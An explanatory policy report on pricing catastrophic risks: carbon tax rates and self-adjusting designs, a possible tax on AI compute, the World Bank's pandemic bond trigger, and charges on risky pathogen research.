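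These choices explain much of the gap between the extremes. Bilal and Känzig measured how economies respond to changes in global temperature, while earlier work used each country's own temperature. Global temperature is more closely correlated with extreme weather, and they found much larger losses. Agarwala and Tol assumed that countries become less vulnerable as they grow richer, so damage shrinks relative to income. Some estimates also leave out whole categories of harm, such as damage to the ocean. When researchers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography included it, the cost rose from $51 to $97.20, as Good Morning America reported in *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026).

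People also disagree about whose harm to count. A national social cost includes only the damage a country's emissions do to that country. During President Trump's first term, the EPA switched to this measure and raised the discount rate, which cut the official figure from $43 to between $3 and $5. A tax at the lower rate would leave most of the externality unpriced, though a government that cares only about its own citizens might still defend the national measure.

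Moore and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote the studies. Of the 68 who replied, more than four-fifths thought the published estimates were too low. Moore and colleagues then reweighted the literature to match the experts' views on discounting and model design, which raised the median from $39 to $185 and the mean from $132 to $283. The survey had a low response rate, and few published models combine all the features that the experts favoured. Tol's *Meta-emulation* (2025) used a larger collection of 14,152 estimates and also found them too low. But replacing the estimates' assumptions about impatience with those from surveys and experiments raised the median by $6 to $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, much less than Moore and colleagues' reweighting did.

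### Rates, revenue and imports

Companies build power stations and factories to last for decades, so they need to know future rates as well as this year's. The US National Academies proposed a price of $40 a tonne in 2021, rising each year by 5 per cent more than inflation. At that pace the price would take about 32 years to reach $190, and by then the social cost would be higher too. The proposal was part of a plan for reaching net-zero emissions. A government may set rates to meet such a target or to match the harm that emissions cause, and the two methods can give very different rates.

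The government also has to decide what to do with the revenue. Switzerland returns two-thirds of the money to residents and businesses regardless of how much energy they use, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 levy*. A household that turns down its heating pays less levy but receives the same rebate. A rebate that rose with the household's fuel bill would cancel this incentive to use less. Most of the remaining third goes to projects such as insulating buildings.

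If a country taxes its own steelmakers and not foreign ones, production may move abroad and take the emissions with it. A border charge on imports can remove the foreign producers' advantage. Suppose making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the importing country taxes emissions at $50 per tonne, and the exporter has already paid $10 per tonne of emissions at home. The border charge on each tonne of steel would be 2 × ($50 − $10) = $80. The European Union began applying such a charge in 2026 to goods including steel, cement and aluminium. The charge is harder to calculate than a tax on fuel, because officials need to know how a foreign factory made the product. An exporter with one clean plant and one dirty plant can also send the clean plant's output to the country with the charge and sell the rest elsewhere.

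A border charge doesn't stop a carbon tax from shifting emissions abroad through fuel prices. Sheehan (2024), in *An Austrian Critique of Using Carbon Taxes to Manage Climate Catastrophe Risk*, points out that lower US demand for fossil fuels could make them cheaper elsewhere and encourage people there to burn more. The United States produced about an eighth of the world's emissions in 2022, so a US tax alone could reduce global emissions only to a limited extent.

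### Rates that adjust themselves

In the example of the two companies, a tax of $40 cut emissions by only 45 tonnes when the second company's costs were higher than expected. The tax would have had to rise to about $44.44 to cut them by 50. A legislature could vote for the increase, or it could write a rule in advance that raises the rate whenever emissions are too high.

Switzerland did the latter. droit-bilingue.ch's copy of the *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012) sets out the steps, which compare emissions from heating fuels with their 1990 level:

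| Year tested | Emissions above this share of the 1990 level | Levy (francs per tonne) | From January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 79% | 60 | 2014 |
| 2014 | 76% | 72 | 2016 |
| 2014 | 78% | 84 | 2016 |
| 2016 | 73% | 96 | 2018 |
| 2016 | 76% | 120 | 2018 |
| 2020 | 67% | 120 | 2022 |

Switzerland missed a target in all four test years, and the levy rose each time. In 2020, emissions were 31 per cent below the 1990 level, short of the 33 per cent target, so the levy rose from 96 to 120 francs, as Swissinfo reported. The rule made the increase automatic, but the government still set the schedule. It added the final step on 25 November 2020, so late in the test year that the threshold could hardly have affected heating that year. The schedule has now run out, and current law provides for no further increases, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *CO2 statistics*.

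A small fuel user has no reason to game such a rule, since its own consumption cannot decide whether the country meets its target. The rule's weak points are its statistics and timing. Officials correct emissions for the weather before comparing them with the threshold, because a mild winter would otherwise look like a success. The correction is sensible, but the choice of formula can decide a close case. Testing single years also gives fuel dealers as a group a reason to shift sales out of a test year. That reason is stronger because the levy rises in jumps. In 2016, an increase in emissions from 76 to 76.1 per cent would have added 24 francs to it.

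In *An Emissions Assurance Mechanism* (2018), the economist Gilbert Metcalf proposes a US carbon tax that would cut energy-related emissions to 45 per cent below their 2005 level by 2035, with a rate that depends on progress towards that goal. For illustration, if the tax normally rose by 4 per cent a year, but by 10 per cent when emissions were above the planned path, a $40 tax would reach about $49 after five years on the path and about $64 after five years above it. Metcalf's purpose was partly political. Some supporters of a carbon tax want it to replace regulations, but environmental groups may refuse that exchange without some assurance that emissions will fall, as Metcalf explained in Resources' *Adding Environmental Certainty to a Carbon Tax*.

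Tying the rate to emissions makes the response to a missed target automatic, but it gives companies less certainty when they plan investments. It also makes the tax work more like a limit on the quantity of emissions, because the rate rises when cutting them proves expensive, even if the harm per tonne has not changed. Emitters could try to keep the rate down by moving emissions into sectors that the official count leaves out, or by lobbying over how the government estimates emissions. Setting the target for cumulative emissions instead of each year's emissions would remove most of the gain from shifting fuel sales between years.

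McKitrick (2007), in *Calling the Carbon Bluff*, suggested tying the tax to warming. The rate in dollars would be 20 times the average temperature anomaly, in degrees Celsius, of the tropical troposphere (the lowest layer of the atmosphere) over the previous three years. In the passage that Econlib published, the starting rate was $4.70, which implies an anomaly of about 0.24°C. Warming of 0.2 to 1.2°C per decade, a range McKitrick took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would add $4 to $24 to the rate each decade. McKitrick argued that people who disagree about climate science could accept this rule, since each side would expect the data to lead to the tax it wanted. Investors in power stations would also have a reason to pay for accurate forecasts.

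This rule is the hardest of the designs to game through behaviour, because no company could manipulate the temperature of the tropics. People could still dispute the data, because research groups process satellite readings differently and sometimes revise them. A volcanic eruption would lower the tax by cooling the air without removing any carbon dioxide. If temperatures fell far enough, the rate would become negative and the government would subsidise emissions, as Mises Wire's *The T3 Tax* notes.

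The more serious problem is that today's temperature is a poor measure of the harm from today's emissions. McKitrick replied in The Christian Science Monitor's *Let policy follow science* that the long delays are in the oceans and the troposphere responds relatively quickly. Even so, a tonne emitted now does damage for centuries, and a tax that rises only after warming occurs will undercharge emissions that cannot be taken back. The level of the tax also depends largely on the multiplier of 20. With an anomaly of 2°C, the tax would be only $40, far below the EPA's estimate.

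Billette de Villemeur and Leroux (2016), in *A liability approach to climate policy*, go further and remove the forecast from the payment. In their carbon liability market, a country that emits carbon dioxide takes on a debt, and it pays as the damage occurs. The debt shrinks as the gas leaves the atmosphere. Let γ be the fraction of a tonne that remains in the air, h the harm that each remaining tonne does later, and β the factor that discounts later costs to the present. The ideal tax at the time of emission is

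τ = β × E[γh]

where E means the expected value. Under the liability market, a country pays γh later, which it values today at β × E[γh]. Its incentive to cut emissions is therefore the same, provided that it discounts the future as society does and expects to pay.

Countries could trade these debts. A government that expected $100 of discounted harm per tonne would pay another government $60 per tonne to take over its liability, and one that expected only $20 would accept. The two would not have to agree on a forecast or a discount rate. Billette de Villemeur and Leroux see this as a way to bring climate sceptics into an agreement, since the sceptics would expect to profit.

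Trading would also move the debts to the governments least inclined to prepare for them. A government could collect the $60, spend it and leave its successors to default. Billette de Villemeur and Leroux consider this danger the scheme's greatest drawback, because a country that expects to default has little reason to cut emissions, and higher emissions make the eventual debt harder to pay. Payment would take decades. A tonne emitted in 1990 had caused about $180 of damage by 2020 and will cause another $1,840 by 2100, according to a 2026 study by Marshall Burke and co-authors that Climate Attribution summarises. Creditors would have collected about 9 per cent of that total after 30 years.

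Someone would have to measure the damage and separate it from what would have happened anyway before payment could follow automatically. Countries that receive compensation would have reason to exaggerate their losses and less reason to build sea walls. The market would also require agreement on the date from which emissions count. Agarwala and Tol calculated which countries would owe money for current emissions after subtracting the harm each suffers from other countries' emissions. They found that carbon-intensive middle-income countries would pay, while the poorest and richest countries would receive money. Rich countries would receive more than they pay partly because their losses are large in dollars, and poorer countries might well refuse to accept this result.

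### When expected damage has no limit

All of these rates depend on a judgement about how much harm to expect, except in the liability market, where each country makes that judgement for itself. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argued that the expected harm might be infinite. Scientists have limited evidence about how the climate behaves under extreme warming, so the probability they assign to worse outcomes falls slowly, which gives the distribution a fat tail. An extra dollar also becomes more valuable as people become poorer. If its value rises fast enough to outweigh the falling probability, the worst outcomes dominate the expected harm, which grows without limit.

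Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a climate catastrophe that leaves people with a fraction c of today's consumption, and that every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is then worth 1/c² times as much as it is today, so people left with a tenth of today's consumption would value it 100 times as highly. The expected value of delivering one dollar to the future is

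0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × ∫₀¹ (1/c²) dc = ∞

On this reasoning, any sacrifice today would be justified if it guaranteed future people one more dollar. But this result depends on the shape of the tail. If the chance of falling below c shrank in proportion to c³, the integral would equal 3 and the expected value would be only 1.02.

Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that Weitzman's result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, the second condition would justify spending almost everything to remove a tiny risk of human extinction, such as an asteroid strike, and societies do not behave that way. Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would require a combination of a very sensitive climate, steeply rising damage and governments that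 do not respond as they learn.

Weitzman did not believe that society should spend an infinite amount either, and proposed limiting the value that the calculation places on avoiding the worst outcome. The answer then depends on the limit. In the example, the expected value of the dollar would be 1.18 if consumption could never fall below 10 per cent of today's level, 2.98 with a floor of 1 per cent, and 20.98 with a floor of 0.1 per cent. Nordhaus's objections are good reasons to reject infinity as a guide to policy, but neither they nor any record of past climates or economies can establish which floor is right.

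Moore and colleagues found signs that the published estimates also have a heavy tail, with a finite mean and an infinite variance. They removed the highest and lowest 0.1 per cent of values before calculating their averages. Their test does not settle the argument, because the spread of published estimates reflects disagreement among models, not the probability of a catastrophe.

A government can therefore defend $190 as the expected harm under stated models and assumptions, but not as the one correct rate. Supporters of a higher rate sometimes call the amount above $190 an insurance premium, a comparison made by Robert Litterman, a former risk manager at Goldman Sachs. Sheehan objects that a carbon tax pays no claims and builds no reserve for victims. This is a fair objection to the word "insurance", since the tax can only make a disaster less likely.

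### Taxing AI development or computing power

A carbon tax works despite uncertainty about its rate because officials can measure the fuel they tax, and the fuel's carbon content determines how much each tonne contributes to climate harm. A Pigouvian tax on AI would also need a base that officials can measure and that rises and falls with the danger.

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from using AI models, to share the gains from AI if many people lost their jobs. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of danger, since a developer could give away a hazardous model and owe nothing.

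*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models harm from misuse directly. Companies in the model adopt a new technology too quickly because they do not bear all the damage it could do. A policy that treats every sector alike, such as a uniform tax on use, helps but generally does not produce the best outcome, because the risk differs between sectors. An AI model that drafts advertisements and one that controls a power grid might use the same amount of computing but differ greatly in expected harm.

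| Possible base | How well could officials measure it? | How could a developer pay less without reducing the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Fairly well, in large data centres | Find more efficient training methods, or train abroad |
| Computing power used to run models | Less well, especially on private machines | Move the work to untaxed hardware |
| Revenue | Well, from company accounts | Give the model away or book sales elsewhere |
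| Results of safety tests | Only with scarce expertise | Train the model to do well on the tests |

Computing power used in training is the most plausible base of the four. Large training runs need many specialised chips, and the European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A threshold can be useful as a rough signal for closer inspection, but a tax needs more precision because it puts a price on every unit. If a developer discovered how to train the same model with half the computing power, its tax would halve while the danger stayed the same.

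Like Shavell's tax on barrels of oil, a flat tax on computing would not reward precautions. A developer that secured its model against theft would pay as much as one that did not, and a developer that tested its model more thoroughly would pay more. Legislators could exempt safety work, but developers would then have a reason to label ordinary research as safety research, and officials would have to judge each claim.

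The rate of a tax on AI models would be harder to set than the rate of a carbon tax. Suppose an accident with a new model could do $10 trillion of harm. The Pigouvian tax on the model would be $10 million if the chance of that accident were one in a million, and $10 billion if it were one in a thousand. Climate economists disagree over a similarly wide range at the extremes, but they can narrow it with measurements of warming and its effects. A self-adjusting rate would not solve this problem. A tax that rose with the number of reported AI accidents would give developers a reason to hide them, and if a catastrophe came without earlier accidents, the rate would still be low when it happened.

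A government could impose a charge on computing to raise money or slow AI development generally, but rewarding safer conduct would also require inspections. The carbon dioxide from generating AI's electricity is simpler to tax, because a tax on power stations' fuel covers it and no one has to count computations.

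## Writing the payout trigger of a pandemic bond

The World Bank issued its pandemic bonds as part of the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which it created after an Ebola epidemic killed about 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. Governments and aid agencies had responded late, and Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, wanted money to be ready before the next outbreak began.

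### How the facility worked

In June 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of three-year bonds and held the buyers' capital. Germany, Japan and the International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank arm that supports the poorest countries, funded the premium investors earned on top of market interest. If an outbreak met the trigger, some or all of the capital would go to the facility for use in IDA countries. The Bank also arranged $105 million of swaps, under which insurance companies collected premiums and promised to pay on the same terms as the bondholders.

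The World Bank (2017) published the terms of the two classes of cover, and *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in the catastrophe bond directory of the trade publication Artemis, lists the modelled losses.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | Pandemic influenza, coronaviruses | Ebola and Marburg, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
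| Interest on the bonds | LIBOR + 6.50% | LIBOR + 11.10% |
| Modelled chance of any loss | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modelled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Most that a coronavirus could take | 16.67% | 100% |

An investor with $1 million in Class B bonds received interest at LIBOR, then the benchmark rate for lending between banks, plus $111,000 a year, against an expected loss of $77,400 a year. Investors wanted more bonds than the World Bank had to sell, so it could offer less interest than it had first proposed. Pension funds bought 42 per cent of the Class B bonds.

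These figures give a rough price for each dollar of expected cover. Artemis puts the premium for bearing the risk at 6.9 per cent a year for Class A and 11.5 per cent for Class B, slightly more than the margins over LIBOR because the World Bank can borrow below that rate. If the swaps cost the same as the bonds, and the expected losses are annual, as is usual for catastrophe bonds, then

yearly premium = 0.069 × $275m + 0.115 × $150m = $36.2m

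expected yearly payout = 0.0357 × $275m + 0.0774 × $150m = $21.4m

Donors therefore paid about $1.69 for each dollar of the model's expected payout. The premium estimate is consistent with the $107.2 million they paid over the three years. *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020) quotes Gunther Kraut of the reinsurer Munich Re, who considered the premiums reasonable for a new financial product.

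Germany initially gave €50 million to the facility's cash window, the discretionary pot for outbreaks that did not qualify for the insurance.

### The payout conditions

To trigger a payout, a coronavirus outbreak had to meet every condition in the table at the same time. The thresholds come from the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). The last column is partly inference because, as Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection points out, the World Bank settled the design in private.

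| Condition | Threshold for a coronavirus | What it guarded against |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | On the list of covered viruses | Paying for a risk that nobody had priced |
| Cases | A rolling total of at least 250 | Paying for a small cluster |
| Deaths | At least 250 in countries that borrow from the World Bank | Paying for a mild disease, or one confined to rich countries |
| Waiting period | At least 12 weeks from the start | Acting on unstable early reports |
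| Confirmation | More than 20% of cases confirmed | Paying for suspected cases of something else |
| Spread | At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries | Paying for a national outbreak |
| Growth | Exponential growth in cases in borrowing countries | Paying when the outbreak was already fading |

The thresholds varied by disease. An influenza payout required at least 5,000 infections within 42 days. Ebola payouts began at 250 deaths and rose with the death toll. The prospectus ran to 386 pages. Alloway reports that investors asked whether a body carried across a border would count towards the spread condition.

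The growth test was the hardest to follow. AIR Worldwide, the firm that checked the conditions, had to clean and smooth WHO's case reports before it could calculate whether new cases were accelerating. Madhav and colleagues suggest that the test was a way to show that an outbreak was still getting worse, and that countries would therefore still need the money when it arrived. Meenan adds that the test lowered the premium by making a payout less likely, but doubts that investors had asked for it, because it made their risk harder to understand.

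Each added condition can only reduce the chance of a payout. If a severe outbreak had a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of seven independent conditions in time, it would have only a 48 per cent chance of meeting them all (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The real conditions were not independent, since a disease that kills many people is also likely to spread, so the true reduction was smaller. But a problem with any one condition, such as a delay in reporting cases, could still block the whole payment.

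### The trigger in three outbreaks

The World Bank's own test case for the facility was the epidemic that had inspired it. Michael Bennett, who ran the Bank's structured finance, said the facility could have raised about $100 million by July 2014, according to Lincoln Daily News' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks*. Money on that scale began to flow only three months later, when deaths had risen tenfold.

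A one-month delay can make the same sum far less useful. The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* cites WHO estimates that an effective response to that epidemic would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later, and $490 million a month after that. A payment of $100 million would have covered the second figure but only about a fifth of the third. The result for 2014 is also weak evidence of how the trigger would perform in other outbreaks, because the trigger's designers already knew how that epidemic had unfolded.

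An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo passed the threshold of 250 deaths in late 2018. Artemis' *Ebola deaths pass pandemic cat bond trigger* reported 296 deaths and calculated that investors would lose 30 per cent of the Class B bonds, or $28.5 million, if the disease also spread to another country. The disease reached Uganda in June 2019, by which time almost 1,400 people had died and the possible loss had risen to 60 per cent. But the contract required 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people died in Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing for an outbreak that killed almost 2,300 people.

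GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* argued that if any outbreak should have triggered the bond, it was the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Madhav and colleagues reply that the insurance was for epidemics in several countries, so critics should object to that choice, not to the details of the trigger. The distinction is useful to a designer, but the choice had a perverse result, because keeping Ebola from taking hold in Uganda was a public health success that also ensured the insurance would not pay. The cash window gave $50 million towards the outbreak, and the World Bank released more than $410 million for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo from sources other than the bonds, according to Alliance magazine.

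For COVID-19, the waiting period began on 31 December 2019, when China told WHO about the new disease, and ended on 24 March 2020. By 27 February, China had recorded more than 2,700 deaths and Iran had reported 26, so the outbreak had passed the thresholds for deaths and spread, although WHO still had to confirm Iran's figure. AIR's first report, in early April, found that growth was not yet positive. Artemis suggests that falling case numbers in China, which were included because China borrows from the World Bank, offset the increases elsewhere. The second report, dated 16 April, found that growth had turned positive in the week beginning 31 March.

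The trigger had taken 107 days, coming 11 weeks after WHO declared an international emergency and seven weeks after Iran's announcement. By then COVID-19 had killed almost 150,000 people. Meenan notes that 59 IDA countries had reported cases, so the disease was already widespread among the recipients. Their combined total was only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 per cent of the world total, which on its own could suggest that the money was still early for them.

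Class B lost all of its $150 million and Class A lost 16.67 per cent of its $275 million, for a total payout of $195.84 million. The steering body based each country's share on its population and reported cases, with extra weight for fragile states. Shares ranged from $1 million to $15 million and averaged about $3 million.

### Basis risk and the cost of waiting

The Congolese outbreak is an example of basis risk, the chance that a trigger fails to pay out when losses are large or pays out when they are small. Designers try to reduce both errors by choosing measurements that track the actual loss, but the two sides of the contract can disagree about what counts as an error.

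Madhav and colleagues describe an imaginary policy that pays after 20 deaths from Nipah, a virus that passes from bats to people. In their example, 40 people in Bangladesh fall ill. Twenty recover, 19 die within three weeks, and the last patient dies a week later. That 20th death triggers the payout, although the outbreak is over. Investors may see the payout as a false alarm, while the government may need the money to cover what it has already spent and to watch for new cases.

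The choice of data affects basis risk too. Euromoney's *Coronavirus* argued that deaths should have counted for more in the World Bank's trigger, because case numbers depend on how much a country is able and willing to test. Deaths are generally more reliable, but people die weeks after they are infected, so a trigger based on deaths will be slower. Poor countries may also miss deaths. The Center for Global Development thought Ebola might have killed more people in Uganda than the records showed.

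An early trigger will often pay for outbreaks that would have died out anyway, because the information available at that stage cannot distinguish them from dangerous ones. These false alarms can still be worth their cost. On WHO's figures for West Africa, spending $5 million in the first month would save money on average if it had just over a 1 per cent chance of avoiding a $490 million response later, even before counting lives saved.

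Insurance is a poor way to fund small, frequent payments. At $1.69 per dollar of expected cover, a $5 million payout with an 80 per cent chance each year would cost $6.76 million a year in premiums, which is more than donors would spend by keeping $5 million in the bank. Insurance suits large sums that donors will rarely need, and an outbreak that justifies a large sum has usually been spreading for some time. Donors can therefore avoid much of the conflict between speed and certainty by using cash for the first weeks and insurance for the rare outbreaks that escape control.

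The World Bank's trigger was slow even for the second purpose. By 2 March 2020, some dealers were seeking bids as low as 5 cents on the dollar for the Class B bonds, so the market already expected investors to lose nearly everything. Confirmation of that loss under the trigger took more than six more weeks.

### Whether to repair the facility or drop it

The economist Olga Jonas, who worked at the World Bank for more than three decades, told Alloway that the triggers had to be late and complex to make a payout less likely. More basically, Jonas objected that the World Bank did not need insurance, because it already had billions of dollars in IDA's emergency funds. She argued that an institution that can borrow cheaply should do so before paying investors to take a risk. Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the Bank, compared the scheme to insuring a toaster.

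The Center for Global Development supported this objection with the Bank's accounts. The Bank's disbursements had changed by more than $430 million, roughly the maximum insurance payout, in eight of the previous nine years, so it could have absorbed a cost of that size. The Bank had also committed about $10 billion in new money to the COVID-19 response before the bonds paid out. To the extent that the payout reimbursed the Bank, the bonds insured the Bank rather than the countries.

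Bangin Brim and Clare Wenham of the London School of Economics found that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the trigger, Rift Valley fever in 2006 and Ebola in West Africa, according to LSE's *World Bank pandemic financing scheme serves private sector interests* (2019). They proposed covering more diseases and dropping the strict rule on cross-border spread. They also reported that investors had received $114.5 million by mid-2019, more than twice what the cash window had paid to fight outbreaks. The $114.5 million is probably too high, because the Centre for Disaster Protection gives it as the total raised for the insurance, and Alloway puts the bondholders' interest at $96 million up to the payout in 2020. Investors had still received more than the cash window had paid out in 2019, but the bond payout reversed this a few months later.

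Daniel Clarke, the Centre for Disaster Protection's director, accepted much of this criticism but wanted the World Bank to fix the facility. In *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, he proposed a simpler trigger that would pay sooner and more often, and acknowledged that it would cost more. He thought the payout was small compared with the premiums because scientists had judged a qualifying outbreak fairly likely, and likely events are expensive to insure. Meenan blamed the growth test for most of the delay and complexity, and advised designers to start with a simple trigger and add to it only as they learned.

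Both sides agree that the money came too late, but they disagree about whether discretionary money would come any sooner. Clarke points out that donors can withdraw when countries need them most, as the United States did when it suspended its payments to WHO in 2020, whereas investors are bound by contract. The World Bank's Crisis Response Window, which is discretionary, had taken an average of 398 days from the start of a crisis to make its first payment. But in March 2020, when the pandemic had the whole world's attention, the Bank acted quickly and on a far larger scale.

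Jonas has the better argument about the World Bank, which could have promised countries the same sums on the same trigger and borrowed the money when it was due. Payouts would still have been automatic, and donors would not have paid the investors' margin. Clarke's argument applies better to institutions that cannot borrow so easily and to outbreaks that rich countries ignore. It also supports making the Bank's promise binding, because an institution that keeps the risk can later decide not to pay.

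On the model's figures, donors could expect to get back about 60 cents for each dollar they paid in premiums. They received $1.83 because a pandemic happened to occur within the three years.

### A procedure for designing a trigger

Madhav and colleagues published a framework for designing triggers in 2025, after finding that no established standard existed. Arranged as a procedure, its main steps are:

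1. Decide what the money is for, who will receive it and at what stage of an outbreak they will need it. Include health workers, finance officials and local organisations in these decisions.
2. Define the event. List the diseases and countries covered, and say whether a new variant counts as a new outbreak. State the exclusions, which may include outbreaks already under way, biological attacks and accidental releases of engineered pathogens.
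3. Choose measurements that track the loss and come promptly from an official source. There must be enough past data to show what is normal. If a government would receive the money, look for a source other than its own reports.
4. Set the thresholds. Smaller payments can start early, with larger ones following as the outbreak grows.
5. Test the draft on past outbreaks, then on simulated ones. Note each case in which it pays wrongly or fails to pay, change the thresholds and test again. The simulations also give the overall chance of a payout, from which investors can work out a premium.
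6. Set aside cash for outbreaks that fit the purpose but miss the trigger, and write down who can release it and on what grounds.
7. Agree on the formula, the data, the firm that will do the calculation and the rules for dividing the money. Tell the public which outbreaks will not qualify.

The fifth step would have exposed the problem with the rule on cross-border spread. A designer could have removed the rule and tested the trigger on an outbreak like the one in the Congo. If the swaps followed the same scale as the bonds and the outbreak passed the growth test, Class B would have paid $45 million once deaths exceeded 250. The designer would then have had to calculate how much more often the new trigger would cause a payout and ask donors whether they would accept the higher premium.

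Simulated outbreaks are necessary because the next real outbreak may not resemble the last. Madhav and colleagues warn against choosing diseases and thresholds only from recent experience. The World Bank avoided part of this mistake by covering viruses that had never caused a large international emergency.

The trigger should be simple, transparent, objective and verifiable, with terms that everyone has agreed in advance. Madhav and colleagues conclude that the World Bank's trigger fell short mainly on simplicity, transparency and ease of checking, but the Centre for Disaster Protection called the facility one of the most transparent schemes of its kind because the Bank had published the full terms. Both descriptions are fair, since anyone could read the growth test but outsiders lacked access to the data and documentation needed to repeat AIR's calculation quickly.

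### Successors to the facility

The World Bank had intended to replace the bonds with an improved version. In April 2019 it was looking for a firm to model the risk for a second facility, which it expected to begin marketing in about May 2020 (World Bank, 2019). It dropped the plan in 2020, as Artemis' *World Bank shelves plan for PEF 2.0 & further pandemic cat bonds* reported. The new bonds would have been hard to sell, because investors had liked catastrophe bonds for the fact that hurricanes seldom coincide with falling share prices, and COVID-19 hit the bonds and the stock market together. One investor nevertheless told Alloway that it would probably have bought a new series that excluded COVID-19.

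A smaller donor fund for preparedness and response initially replaced the facility. The largest successor is the Pandemic Fund, which mainly pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers between emergencies. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compares the $1.85 billion the fund had raised by then with an estimated annual gap of $10.5 billion in international aid for pandemic preparedness.

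The Pandemic Fund's board has discretion over whether to release money in an emergency, but it works to fixed deadlines. Under the fund's *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025), the main prompt for the board to consider releasing money is a WHO declaration of an international emergency, after which it must meet within three weeks. If it approves, countries with existing projects attend a briefing within a week and have two more weeks to request changes, and the fund aims to answer within another one or two weeks. The process should take no more than about eight weeks from the declaration, compared with a minimum of 14 weeks from the start of an outbreak under the bonds. However, the eight weeks exclude the time before the declaration, which WHO may take weeks or months to make. In the 2026 Ebola epidemic, the fund announced its approval 16 days after the declaration.

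African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that insures governments, covers Senegal against Ebola, Marburg and meningitis. Its trigger for Ebola and Marburg uses laboratory-confirmed cases, so it can pay much earlier than one that requires hundreds of deaths. Madhav and colleagues note, however, that case counts are uncertain that early in an outbreak. Gavi's First Response Fund reserves 80 per cent of its money for buying vaccines against diseases for which it has no programme, sometimes before anyone knows whether the vaccines will work.

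Private cover often insures businesses against lost income. Pathogen Rx, one such product, combines infections and deaths with an index of public fear, and requires proof of loss. The proof requirement reduces the chance of paying a company that has lost nothing, but it slows payment. The parametric reinsurance for Indonesia and the Philippines that Willard reported in November 2026 shows that insurers are still willing to sell outbreak cover.

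Chinese issuers also sold more than 2.3 trillion yuan of "pandemic bonds" in 2020 and 2021, according to *Advancing sustainable financing through pandemic bond*. These resembled ordinary debt and did not insure anyone against a future pandemic. Alloway reports that the issuers of China's "anti-epidemic bonds" used most of the money to refinance existing loans.

The Asian Development Bank has also proposed paying a country when an outbreak begins in a neighbouring one. The country receiving the money could then screen travellers and prepare laboratories before its first case. Madhav and colleagues think the idea is worth exploring, but expect donors to find it hard to justify while the country with the outbreak is still short of money.

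### Whether the payout reduced the risk of a pandemic

The $195.84 million could not have prevented the COVID-19 pandemic, which was already under way when the trigger was met. Countries spent the money on protective equipment, tests, oxygen and hospital beds, which may well have saved lives. But the World Bank alone planned to spend $160 billion on the response over 15 months, more than 800 times the payout. Madhav and colleagues were still calling for a proper independent evaluation of the facility in 2025.

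The trigger required deaths in at least two countries, so the insurance could pay only after an outbreak had crossed a border. This design made prevention nearly impossible. At best, a payout could have stopped a regional epidemic from becoming a global one, as the World Bank hoped it would have done had the insurance existed in 2014.

Insurance can also reduce risk before an outbreak if the premium falls when the insured party takes precautions. Donors paid the premium for the pandemic bonds, so a country saved no money on it by improving its laboratories. *Health as a “global public good”*, published before the bonds were issued, warned that the facility might even draw donors' money away from prevention.

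The discretionary cash window had a better chance of containing a disease. Its $61.4 million reached the Democratic Republic of the Congo while health workers could still trace contacts and vaccinate people, and neither Ebola outbreak became a regional epidemic. The cash was a small share of spending on the larger outbreak, so it is impossible to say how much it contributed to that outcome.

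## Charging laboratories for the pandemic risk they create

A laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens pays for its staff, equipment and containment, but not for the chance that it will start a pandemic. This externality became a public controversy in 2012, when research groups published experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. Such work is a form of gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties. Supporters expected it to improve surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident or misuse of the results could cause the pandemic it was meant to prevent. The US government hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to weigh the risks against the benefits, but Gryphon could quantify only the risks.

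The proposal by Farquhar and colleagues needs only those numbers. An assessor would estimate a project's expected harm, convert it into money and add it to the cost of the grant. Reviewers would then weigh the project's scientific merit against its full cost, as they already do for research whose benefits nobody can quantify.

### Who would set the price and who would pay

In one version of the scheme, the law would make laboratories strictly liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance. Insurers would have reason to estimate the risk carefully, because they would lose money if they charged too little. In the other version, a state body would commission the estimate and each laboratory would pay a charge to a central authority. The funder bears the cost in both versions, because the grant includes the premium or charge.

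Suppose a funder is considering two ways to study how influenza spreads. Experiments on an enhanced live virus would cost $1 million and carry $5 million of expected harm, while a safer method would cost $2 million and carry almost none. A charge equal to the expected harm would raise the cost of the live-virus project to $6 million, and reviewers would then choose it only if they expected its results to be worth three times as much as those of the safer method. The laboratory could also save $2.5 million of the charge by improving containment enough to halve the risk.

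To limit paperwork, Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting one price for each broad category of work, but a flat charge would not reward better containment. They also suggest raising research budgets, so that the scheme changes which research is done without reducing the total amount. As with the rebate from Switzerland's carbon levy, the extra money could not depend on how much each laboratory had paid.

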